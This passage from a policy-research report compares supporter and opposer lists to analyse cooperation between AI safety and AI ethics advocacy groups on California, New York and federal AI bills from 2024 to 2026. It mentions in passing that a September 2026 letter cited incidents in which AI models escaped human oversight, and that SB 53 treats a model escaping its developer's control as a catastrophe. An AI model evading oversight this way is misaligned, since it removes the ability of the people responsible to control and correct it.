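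According to Wiener, the governor faulted the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The next year he introduced SB 53, a narrower bill.

### The failure of AB 2930

AB 2930 never reached the governor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) shows that by 28 August amendments had narrowed the bill mainly to decisions about employment, along with government benefits and penalties. It no longer covered housing, education or financial services, but it still had 31 opponents. Three days later, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), Senator Thomas Umberg had the bill moved to the inactive file, where bills wait if nobody calls a vote, and it died there. Umberg had voted for the bill in July, so his request didn't necessarily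 mean he opposed it.

The list of AB 2930's supporters on 28 August contained the same 13 organisations as in July. The Assembly passed SB 1047 that day, when the safety camp's campaign was strongest, but none of the camp's groups had registered support for AB 2930, the discrimination bill. The list of opponents had changed since July, so Senate staff had updated the page in that time.

None of the unions in SB 1047's coalition was on AB 2930's list either, although the bill was by then largely about employment. SEIU California had asked in April for the bill to leave out the management of existing employees, so it may have been waiting for a better bill. In 2025 it and TechEquity sponsored Bauer-Kahan's next bill on the subject, AB 1018 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *Automated decision systems*, 2025), so indifference to automated decisions probably doesn't explain its silence in 2024.

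### Specialisation and lack of staff

Many of the groups that backed only one bill had no reason to look at the other. Harvard's AI safety students had little reason to study California's rules on hiring software. Legal Aid at Work, which helps people with employment problems, would have had to learn a new subject before taking a position on models that cost $100 million to train. Small organisations like these make up most of both lists, and their silence on the other bill is almost no evidence of how they felt about the other camp.

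The best-known ethics organisations, AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, don't appear among the supporters of SB 1047 in June or of AB 2930 in April, July or August, even though AB 2930 addressed the harms they had spent years documenting. They seem not to have been registering positions on Californian bills that year, or at least not on these two, so their absence from SB 1047's supporters may not have been a refusal to help the Center for AI Safety. Identity would be a more plausible explanation if they had supported AB 2930 and ignored SB 1047.

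Encode Justice, which had criticised factionalism between the camps, is the most interesting organisation missing from all three of AB 2930's lists. It had lobbyists in Sacramento and must have known about the bill, since its own bill needed approval from a committee that Bauer-Kahan chaired. Until late August, AB 2930 also covered some criminal-justice decisions, the subject on which Encode Justice had begun.

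Hostility to the ethics camp can't plausibly explain why Encode Justice, given its history, stayed silent on AB 2930, a discrimination bill. The group may have disliked AB 2930's text, been too busy with SB 1047, or already been moving towards the safety camp's priorities. Other groups may have had similar reasons, so their silence is weak evidence that they disliked the other camp.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had a stronger reason to register support. Its affiliate had told journalists in 2023 that addressing present harms was crucial, and endorsing AB 2930 would have been an easy way to show that this was sincere. It would also have pleased the chair of a committee that could have weakened or stopped SB 1047. On the interest account, this was a good opportunity for a trade, but the fund apparently didn't take it. However, about half of SB 1047's supporters in June were companies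 and investors, and some of them might have objected to the fund endorsing a bill that regulated small developers.

### What two ethics advocates thought of SB 1047

Alex Hanna of DAIR criticised SB 1047 for its focus on existential risk, while Samantha Gordon of TechEquity called the bill's passage important progress. Both worked for organisations concerned with the harms AI was already causing, so the identity account would lead us to expect similar reactions.

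Hanna's criticism fits the belief account better. The year before, she had helped write the brief on general-purpose AI that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed. She had evidently accepted appearing beside him on a text about training data, disclaimers and developers' responsibilities. SB 1047 came from the lobbying arm of his organisation, but it defined harm as mass casualties and enormous financial losses, so the problem being addressed had changed more than the people involved. The comparison is imperfect because Hendrycks was one of many signatories to the brief, whereas his organisation was a sponsor of SB 1047.

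Gordon's praise is evidence against a large identity penalty at TechEquity, because someone who wanted to keep a rival at a distance could have said nothing. The praise was weaker than formal support, since a favourable comment takes little work and commits the group to nothing. TechEquity wasn't on SB 1047's list of supporters in June, and was spending its effort that summer on AB 2930. TechEquity's principles also give it a reason to welcome SB 1047 on its merits, because the bill put the burden on developers to show that their models were reasonably safe.

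Neither TechEquity nor DAIR was on the June list of supporters, although TechEquity viewed the bill favourably and DAIR was critical of it. Their positions would have looked the same from the list alone.

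## State frontier-AI laws after the veto: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53, which covered the same subject as SB 1047 but put much lighter duties on developers. If ethics groups had not supported SB 1047 because of its requirements, some of them should have supported SB 53.

One of the bill's sponsors also changed, so comparing 2024 with 2025 can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the sponsor. A comparison within 2025 is cleaner, because the bill's author and all three sponsors stayed the same while its content changed substantially in July and again in September.

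### From safety duties to disclosure

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about safety, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to make their models reasonably safe. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. It also has to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, report serious incidents to the state and let its safety staff report dangers without retaliation. The law doesn't set a particular standard for the framework, but the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow the one it published.

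SB 53, like SB 1047, addresses catastrophes and does not cover harms such as those from biased hiring tools. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or other crimes that a model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill that contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In July Wiener added disclosure requirements, drawing on a report by experts Governor Newsom had appointed after his veto. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. Its own analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, argues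 that the public shouldn't expect developers to assess themselves honestly, and Wiener agreed to require independent audits from 2030.

The audits lasted less than two months. The table draws on the committee's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer explains its safeguards | Developer explains its safeguards |
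| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer discloses whether it can | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats |
| Developers with full duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Those with revenue over $100 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
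| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Safety staff, but no contractors |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training costs, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the September amendments, companies' assessments of models used only internally also became confidential. The theft of a model now counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Encode's Adam Billen was more positive in testimony recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), saying the changes addressed "good faith concerns" and pointing out that they added transparency duties for smaller developers. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Legislature's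 *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it later that month.

### The change of sponsors

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which isn't among the bill's registered supporters in April, July or September. The fund's parent organisation had released the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so the fund's departure removed the sponsor that ethics groups were most likely to object to.

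But the Secure AI Project is also a safety group, and some of the same people were involved in both bills. Nathan Calvin spoke for the Action Fund in 2024 and was Encode's general counsel by July 2025. An ethics group that had avoided SB 1047 because it came from the safety camp had nearly as much reason to avoid SB 53.

The sponsors also changed how they justified the bill. In 2024 Calvin told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, but he still warned of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. In a press release about the July amendments, the sponsors emphasised transparency and said the bill would turn promises the largest companies had already made into law (Encode AI, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supplied the warnings about severe risks.

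Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action had her own reason for supporting the bill. At the September hearing she spoke only about the CalCompute cluster, and said Stanford had about 300 specialised AI chips while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the discrimination bills, called the cluster the one part everybody should agree on, because more competition would make AI more equitable. A group with ethics concerns could therefore find something to like in SB 53, though SB 1047 would have created the same cluster.

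### Support for three versions of the bill

SB 53 had 16 registered supporters in April, 38 in July and 54 in September, counting three entries for Encode as one organisation. All 38 July supporters were still on the list after amendments removed the bill's audit requirement and most of its maximum penalty.

This is only weak evidence against the prediction that support follows content. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only the week before. A group that wanted audits could also reasonably prefer a weak law to another veto. The list of supporters grew both when the bill became stricter and when it became weaker, so the sponsors' recruiting probably explains more of the growth than the bill's content does.

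The bill's content had a clearer effect on businesses' positions. Nobody had registered opposition by the April hearing, when the bill put few duties on companies. By the July hearing, after Wiener had added the disclosure duties, two organisations opposed it and four more opposed it unless amended. Those four included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had all opposed SB 1047 outright. In September these three still wanted changes, but they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements".

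Anthropic formally endorsed SB 53 after the September amendments. In its letter, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said it already followed the practices that the bill required and worried that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on them. Holding competitors to its own standards would help Anthropic commercially, so it had something of the bootlegger's motive even if its concern about safety was sincere.

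About half of the 16 organisations that joined between July and September work on behalf of children, parents or young people. They include Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and the Parents Television and Media Council. SB 53 did little directly for these groups. When a legislator asked Wiener about worst cases, he mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but acknowledged that these cases might not meet the bill's definitions.

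This fits the identity account's prediction about distant groups. But Encode already worked with child-safety organisations and had just organised letters from parents against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Encode may have recruited them simply because it knew them.

### The organisations that moved

Oakland Privacy offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, and supported SB 53 without conditions from April onwards. This seems to show a group responding to content, but it made the same move on the discrimination bills, from conditional support for AB 2930 in 2024 to full support for its successor, AB 1018, in 2025. It was therefore no more reluctant to support the safety camp's bill than the discrimination bill in either year. It kept supporting SB 53 after Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, so it wasn't interested only in the whistleblower protections and the computing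 cluster.

TechEquity's support for SB 53 is harder to explain. The group wasn't among SB 1047's supporters in June 2024, though TechEquity's Samantha Gordon later praised that bill's passage. Its advocacy arm, TechEquity Action, wasn't listed as a supporter of SB 53 in April 2025 but was by 16 July. Yet SB 53 fits TechEquity's principles less well than SB 1047 did, because it only requires developers to explain their precautions.

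The bill's content alone therefore doesn't explain why TechEquity became more supportive. The departure of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund might have helped, as the identity account suggests. It is at least as plausible that TechEquity traded support with Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors, which was supporting TechEquity's own bill by April 2025. TechEquity was supporting SB 53 by July. But Economic Security California Action had also backed AB 2930 the year before, so it may not have needed anything in return. The fight over the federal moratorium took place in the same months and could also have brought the groups closer.

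The September analysis quotes only Anthropic's letter of support, so it doesn't reveal Oakland Privacy's or TechEquity's reasons.

A broader test is to follow the 13 organisations that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as supporters of AB 2930 in July 2024. Eight of them supported AB 1018, so most stayed with the subject of discrimination. Only TechEquity and Economic Security California Action supported SB 53. The latter had already backed SB 1047, so the milder content of SB 53 attracted only one more of the 13.

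The Center for AI and Digital Policy appears as a supporter of SB 53 in all three lists. It arguably belongs to the ethics camp, since it works mainly on rights and democratic control. But its president had signed the 2023 pause letter, so it was already willing to appear beside safety groups. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League were again absent from both bills' lists.

### AB 1018 and the overlap in 2025

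AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It covered decisions about jobs, housing, health care, loans, bail and much else. Developers would have to test their systems for accuracy and discriminatory effects, and people would have a right to correct wrong data and appeal decisions. Unlike the earlier bills, it also required independent audits.

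The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists 57 supporters in July, more than four times as many as AB 2930 had at the same stage. Six organisations supported both AB 1018 and SB 53: AB 1018's two sponsors, SEIU California and TechEquity Action, along with Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The total is seven if the Tech Oversight Project, which supported AB 1018, and Tech Oversight California, which supported SB 53, count as one organisation.

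| Lists compared | First bill | Second bill | On both | Overlap score | Share of shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of SB 1047 and AB 2930, June and July 2024 | 39 | 13 | 1 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Supporters of SB 53 and AB 1018, both July 2025 | 38 | 57 | 5 or 6 | 0.06 or 0.07 | 13% or 16% |
| Supporters of SB 53 and AB 1018, September and July 2025 | 54 | 57 | 6 or 7 | 0.06 or 0.07 | 11% or 13% |
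| Opponents of SB 53 and AB 1018, September and July 2025 | 9 | 66 | 8 | 0.12 | 89% |

The supporters' score roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, almost entirely because the lists became nearly equal in length, which raised the highest possible score from 0.33 to 0.95. The actual score was about 6% of the maximum in both years, or 7% in 2025 if the two Tech Oversight groups are the same.

The 2025 overlap was also much smaller than expected by chance, so groups were still choosing bills mainly by subject. If the supporters of SB 53 and AB 1018 had been drawn at random from 200 active organisations, about 15 would have supported both.

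Businesses were much more consistent. Every organisation that opposed SB 53, outright or unless amended, also opposed AB 1018, except the Insights Association. (This treats the Business Software Association on one list and the Business Software Alliance on the other as the same group.) As in spring 2024, the two bills shared many opponents but few supporters.

Both bills lost audit requirements. In July, after business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained about the cost of audits, Bauer-Kahan agreed to delay AB 1018's audits of developers until 2030 and drop its audits of companies that used the systems. SB 53 lost its audit requirement two months later. The two campaigns could have defended independent auditing together, but the small overlap between them suggests that few campaigners did.

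The University of California supported SB 53, which made it the preferred host for CalCompute, and opposed AB 1018, which would have regulated public bodies that used automated decision systems. A group can take both positions without caring about either the safety or the ethics camp.

### Support in one direction

No safety group was among AB 1018's supporters in April or July. Of the six organisations that supported both bills, four are generalists and two, TechEquity and Oakland Privacy, could reasonably be placed in the ethics camp. If we count those two as ethics groups, the safety camp's priority bill had some support from the ethics camp. Otherwise, neither camp supported the other's bill.

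Either way, this differs from the 2023 open letters, when most of the people who crossed between the camps came from the safety side. It also suggests that ethics groups are not always the more reluctant partners.

Encode's silence on AB 1018 is the hardest to excuse, because it had the same reasons to support that bill as it had to support AB 2930. The audits in the original version of AB 1018 would also have helped create the auditing industry that SB 53 needed. Identity can explain why Encode didn't endorse the bill, but so can the risk of making new enemies. AB 1018 had 66 opponents, including hospitals, insurers and credit unions that had taken no position on SB 53. Encode had good reason not to antagonise them while it was trying to get a frontier-AI bill past a governor who had vetoed the last one.

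### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both houses of the legislature in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, but it was stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while SB 53's limit was $1 million.

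In July the committee had also described independent audits as perhaps the most significant difference between the bills. But its footnote links to print A of the New York bill, and the legislature passed print B, so the comparison may not describe the final text. The committee didn't repeat the claim in September.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones but kept the 72-hour deadline.

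Supporters of the original RAISE Act had to decide whether the weaker version was still worth backing, much as SB 53's supporters did in September. But unlike California's committees, New York's legislature doesn't publish lists of supporters and opponents with its bills, so it isn't possible to calculate a comparable overlap score.

The New York case isn't fully independent of the Californian one either. In July 2025, Bauer-Kahan's committee used the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline to argue for faster reporting in SB 53, and Wiener agreed to the 24-hour rule for imminent threats. Five months later, SB 53 became the model for New York's amendments. A New York group that accepted the final RAISE Act therefore accepted terms that Wiener, Newsom's staff and California's lobbyists had largely settled.

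## The defence of state AI laws in Washington, 2025 and 2026

While California and New York were working on their frontier-AI bills, Republicans in Congress were pushing for preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. It threatened laws that mattered to both camps, so it is the best test so far of the interest account's prediction that a shared threat produces a joint campaign.

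### A threat to both camps' laws

The House passed the first version of the ban on enforcing state AI laws on 22 May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, a large budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (*The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*). Frontier-AI bills regulate models, and laws against biased hiring or lending software regulate automated decisions, so the ban covered the priorities of both AI safety and AI ethics advocates.

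The ethics camp had more to lose immediately. Colorado already had a law against algorithmic discrimination (the Colorado AI Act), and several states had rules on facial recognition. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, so safety groups were mainly defending states' power to pass future laws. That power was valuable because Congress had done so little. James Steyer, founder of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, complained that Congress had passed only one AI safety law (Common Sense Media, 2025).

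### The letters against the moratorium

The National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC's) *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to House leaders dated 19 May, had 141 signatories, including NCLC. Two were safety groups: Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards in Washington. DAIR, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of over 240 groups, signed for the ethics camp. Most of the rest were generalists, such as unions, consumer groups and arts organisations.

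DAIR's signature is the most surprising, given Timnit Gebru's attack on the Future of Life Institute and Alex Hanna's criticism of SB 1047. But the letter was mostly about discrimination, children, health care and deepfakes. One sentence also mentioned cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons, but the letter did not mention extinction or loss of control. Each camp could find its own concerns in the letter without accepting the other's view of AI, much as Stix and Maas had recommended. The signatories told Congress that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

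One more name on a list of 141 barely changes a bill's chances, so under the rule for signing, neither DAIR nor Encode had much practical reason to sign. A large identity penalty would have stopped them. But the penalty is probably small for any group on such a long list, and signing a letter that somebody else has written takes little time. The identity account itself predicts less reluctance to join a broad coalition.

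Some groups also sent separate letters. Two days after the joint letter, Encode, Common Sense Media and two other youth and child-safety groups led a letter from 77 organisations, mainly about the dangers to children. In June the Leadership Conference organised a letter to the Senate with 60 signatories, none of them an AI safety group. It specifically defended the Colorado AI Act and laws on facial recognition. The signatories pointed out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition systems were Black.

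At least 27 of the 60 signatories of the separate civil-rights letter had signed alongside Encode and ARI in May, so the letter is poor evidence that its signatories were avoiding the safety camp. The Leadership Conference apparently wanted to tell senators more about matters that a letter from 141 groups could mention only briefly.

### An offer to exempt some laws

In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Groups campaigning for children or artists could have accepted the exemptions and left the other groups to oppose the moratorium without them.

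Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and the Young People's Alliance led more than 130 organisations in rejecting the compromise on 30 June. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Data & Society and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. They argued that the exemptions would fail in court because laws written to deal with AI burden it by design. Since they didn't think the compromise would really protect their own laws, their refusal is weak evidence of loyalty to the other groups.

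The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also opposed the compromise. In *The Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “NO” on Cruz-Blackburn Amendment 2602*, it warned senators that it would count the vote when scoring their records. It gave the same warning in *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*, which supported a rival amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Blackburn had by then joined the sponsors of that amendment, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

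The two camps can't take most of the credit for such a lopsided vote, because many Republican senators had reasons to oppose the moratorium that were unrelated to either camp. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both the Leadership Conference and the conservative Heritage Foundation, which wanted to protect the constitutional role of state legislatures.

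### The defence bill and the executive order

The threat of preemption returned soon after the vote, so there was little time to see whether the alliance would weaken without it. On 23 July many of the same groups wrote to President Trump about reports that his AI Action Plan would include preemption. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they told him there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Encode, DAIR, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference all signed again. The text and signatories were close to those of May, so renewing the coalition had taken little effort.

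In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. More than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). This time AI Now signed alongside DAIR and Data & Society, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, signed alongside Encode. Of the main letters, this one had the most signatories from the two camps.

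Demand Progress, a generalist group, convened the November letter and had led a campaign against the earlier moratorium, according to its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Its role fits the finding by Pritoni and colleagues that third parties help to bring allies together. An ethics institute's decision to accept an invitation from Demand Progress may be weak evidence of how it would have responded to one from a safety group.

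ARI and the Future of Life Institute didn't sign the November letter, but ARI was publicising a similar letter from more than 290 state lawmakers. Others also campaigned separately:

- EFF wrote its own letter opposing preemption in the defence bill, a standalone bill or an executive order.
- Matsui (2025) and other members of the House cited Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53, as well as a Utah AI law.
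- Whistleblower organisations opposed any federal measure that would override state AI laws, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

Negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill they released on 7 December. Trump then signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds over their AI laws. It singled out laws against algorithmic discrimination. In the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*, Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, called the order's exemptions "hollow carveouts" and said advocates could never support a ban on local protections while there were no federal safeguards.

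Colorado's discrimination law was the first state AI law to fall. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Two weeks later, the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force intervened on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked the law three days later. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, and by July they had repealed the original, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

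Unlike the moratorium, this attack threatened a law that mattered mainly to one camp. A safety group that spoke up for Colorado's law would have been defending its allies' interests rather than its own. Safety groups signed two joint letters to congressional leaders later that year, and neither mentions the law. But the court's order came less than three weeks after the lawsuit, which left little time to organise a defence, and the law was dead or dying by the time of the letters.

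### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

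This division offered something to each camp. The ethics camp could hope to keep discrimination laws, because they mostly govern the use of AI. The safety camp would lose the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but gain federal rules much like them. The draft used SB 53's revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophe, but set heavier fines, of up to $1 million a day.

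Safety groups objected anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said the draft didn't justify overriding the states. He pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection as well as those on frontier AI. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun advertising in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, and it published a letter from state lawmakers opposing the three-year freeze (ARI, 2026).

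On 18 June AI Now, Data & Society and the Alliance for Secure AI signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), which had 138 signatories. They conceded that the draft's proposals on audits and enforcement were legitimate, but wanted Congress to pass them without preemption. They also argued that development and use could not be separated in practice. They wrote that a company can stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, or an algorithm from denying loans because of race, only by changing how it trains the system. Companies could therefore challenge almost any state law as a regulation of development.

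This letter is better evidence of an alliance than those of 2025 because the draft gave each camp a reason to abandon the other. AI Now hadn't registered support for SB 53, yet it opposed a bill that would mainly have replaced SB 53 and similar laws. But if the signatories were right about the courts, the draft also endangered discrimination laws, so self-interest was enough to explain AI Now's signature. Only one clear safety group signed, and Encode, ARI and the Leadership Conference did not. ARI was already opposing the draft separately, but it is unclear why the other two didn't sign.

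Generalist groups had their own objections. The Consumer Federation of America criticised the draft in its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) for failing to protect people's data, finances and livelihoods. It also signed the June letter.

### The civil-rights campaign of summer 2026

On 16 July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and 29 other organisations wrote to a House Democratic commission on AI about what they wanted Congress to pass. They asked for compulsory bias testing, independent audits, privacy protections, retraining for workers and no preemption. They also wanted the law to guarantee disparate impact liability, which the Trump administration was trying to abolish. This liability lets people sue over a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without proving intent to discriminate.

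ARI signed. If it counts as a safety group, as Roll Call's description suggests, this is a rare case of a safety group supporting the ethics camp's own agenda instead of joining it against a common threat. But ARI also campaigns on AI's effects on families and consumers, so someone could reasonably class it as a generalist, in which case no safety group signed.

The civil-rights groups also wanted Congress to pass a bill. The Lawyers' Committee's *AI Civil Rights Act* presents it as a way to require independent audits, because companies' internal checks for bias aren't enough. In August, Brown's *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (2026) reported the groups' fear that new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI. EFF meanwhile joined others in urging the Federal Trade Commission to withdraw a proposed policy on the "suppression of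 accuracy" in AI (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026).

### The letter of 16 September

By September the Senate was discussing a law much closer to the safety camp's aims. Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws.

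On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. They warned that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to examine advanced models, and states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

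Seven of the organisations were safety groups: the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Humans in Control is harder to classify but may be an eighth. The other 12 were generalists, including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individuals included Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

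In 2023, warnings about existential risk had come mainly from AI researchers, companies and safety groups. Now a magazine publisher best known for testing consumer products had signed one. The signatories cited whistleblowers' accounts and incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, so events may have changed some generalists' beliefs. Or they may have signed mainly because they supported the demands, as several of the pause letter's signatories did.

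No ethics institute or civil-rights coalition signed. The table shows how this compares with the other main letters.

| Organisation | May 2025 | June 2025, civil rights | July 2025 | Nov. 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026, civil rights | Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
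| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Encode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ARI | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand Progress or an affiliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

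Only three organisations signed both the civil-rights letter of July 2026 and the September letter: ARI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action. The two letters had 47 distinct signatories, so their overlap score is 3/47, or 0.06. By contrast, 8 of the September letter's 20 signatories and at least 12 of the civil-rights letter's 30 had also signed the broad letter of June 2026. Groups that had opposed the same bill in June mostly joined separate coalitions once they began to say what they wanted instead.

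Yet the two coalitions' demands were partly compatible. Both wanted compulsory independent audits and opposed letting federal law weaken state protections. They disagreed mainly about what auditors should look for, as AI Now and the safety camp had in 2023. The September letter listed whistleblowers and children's chatbots, but not discrimination, as other subjects for Congress, so a civil-rights group would have gained little by signing.

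AI Now's absence from the September list is hard to attribute to a general refusal to appear beside safety groups, because it had signed with the Alliance for Secure AI in June. By September the text had changed from defending state laws to warning of existential risk, which favours the belief account, especially as AI Now publicised its chief AI scientist's criticism of extinction claims two months later. But the signatories had changed too. The September list included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and AI Now would have been one of 21 organisations instead of one of 138.

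It is also unclear whether anyone invited the absent groups. The organisers could easily have reached the Leadership Conference, because Common Cause's president sits on its board. If they left out any mention of discrimination because they didn't expect civil-rights groups to sign, their own choice helped produce the split.

### A bargain over catastrophic risk

The Senate talks offered the safety camp a more tempting trade than the Great American AI Act had. Power to block a dangerous model would go well beyond SB 53, which requires little more than disclosure. The ethics camp would gain nothing comparable and could lose state protections against discrimination if the bill overrode state laws broadly.

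The seven safety groups rejected at least one version of this trade when they asked Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The negotiators had not yet published any text, so the groups weren't turning down a definite offer. They also committed to less than the civil-rights groups, whose July letter opposed any preemption of state AI safeguards. The safety groups' September letter defended the states' right to add to whatever rules Congress set, which might not help Colorado or California if Congress overrode their rules on discrimination without setting any of its own.

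Several positions since 2025 have left similar room for a deal. The groups that opposed the Great American AI Act said Congress shouldn't override state laws until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area. Wiley's objection to the executive order likewise depended on the absence of federal safeguards. A bill with strong rules on both catastrophes and discrimination might satisfy these conditions and still override the states. If a bill had strong rules only on catastrophes, it would show whether safety groups would give up a federal law they want in order to keep state laws that matter more to the ethics camp.

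Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from by September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state laws to remain a patchwork but thought the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

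## Broad coalitions and splits within the camps, 2025 and 2026

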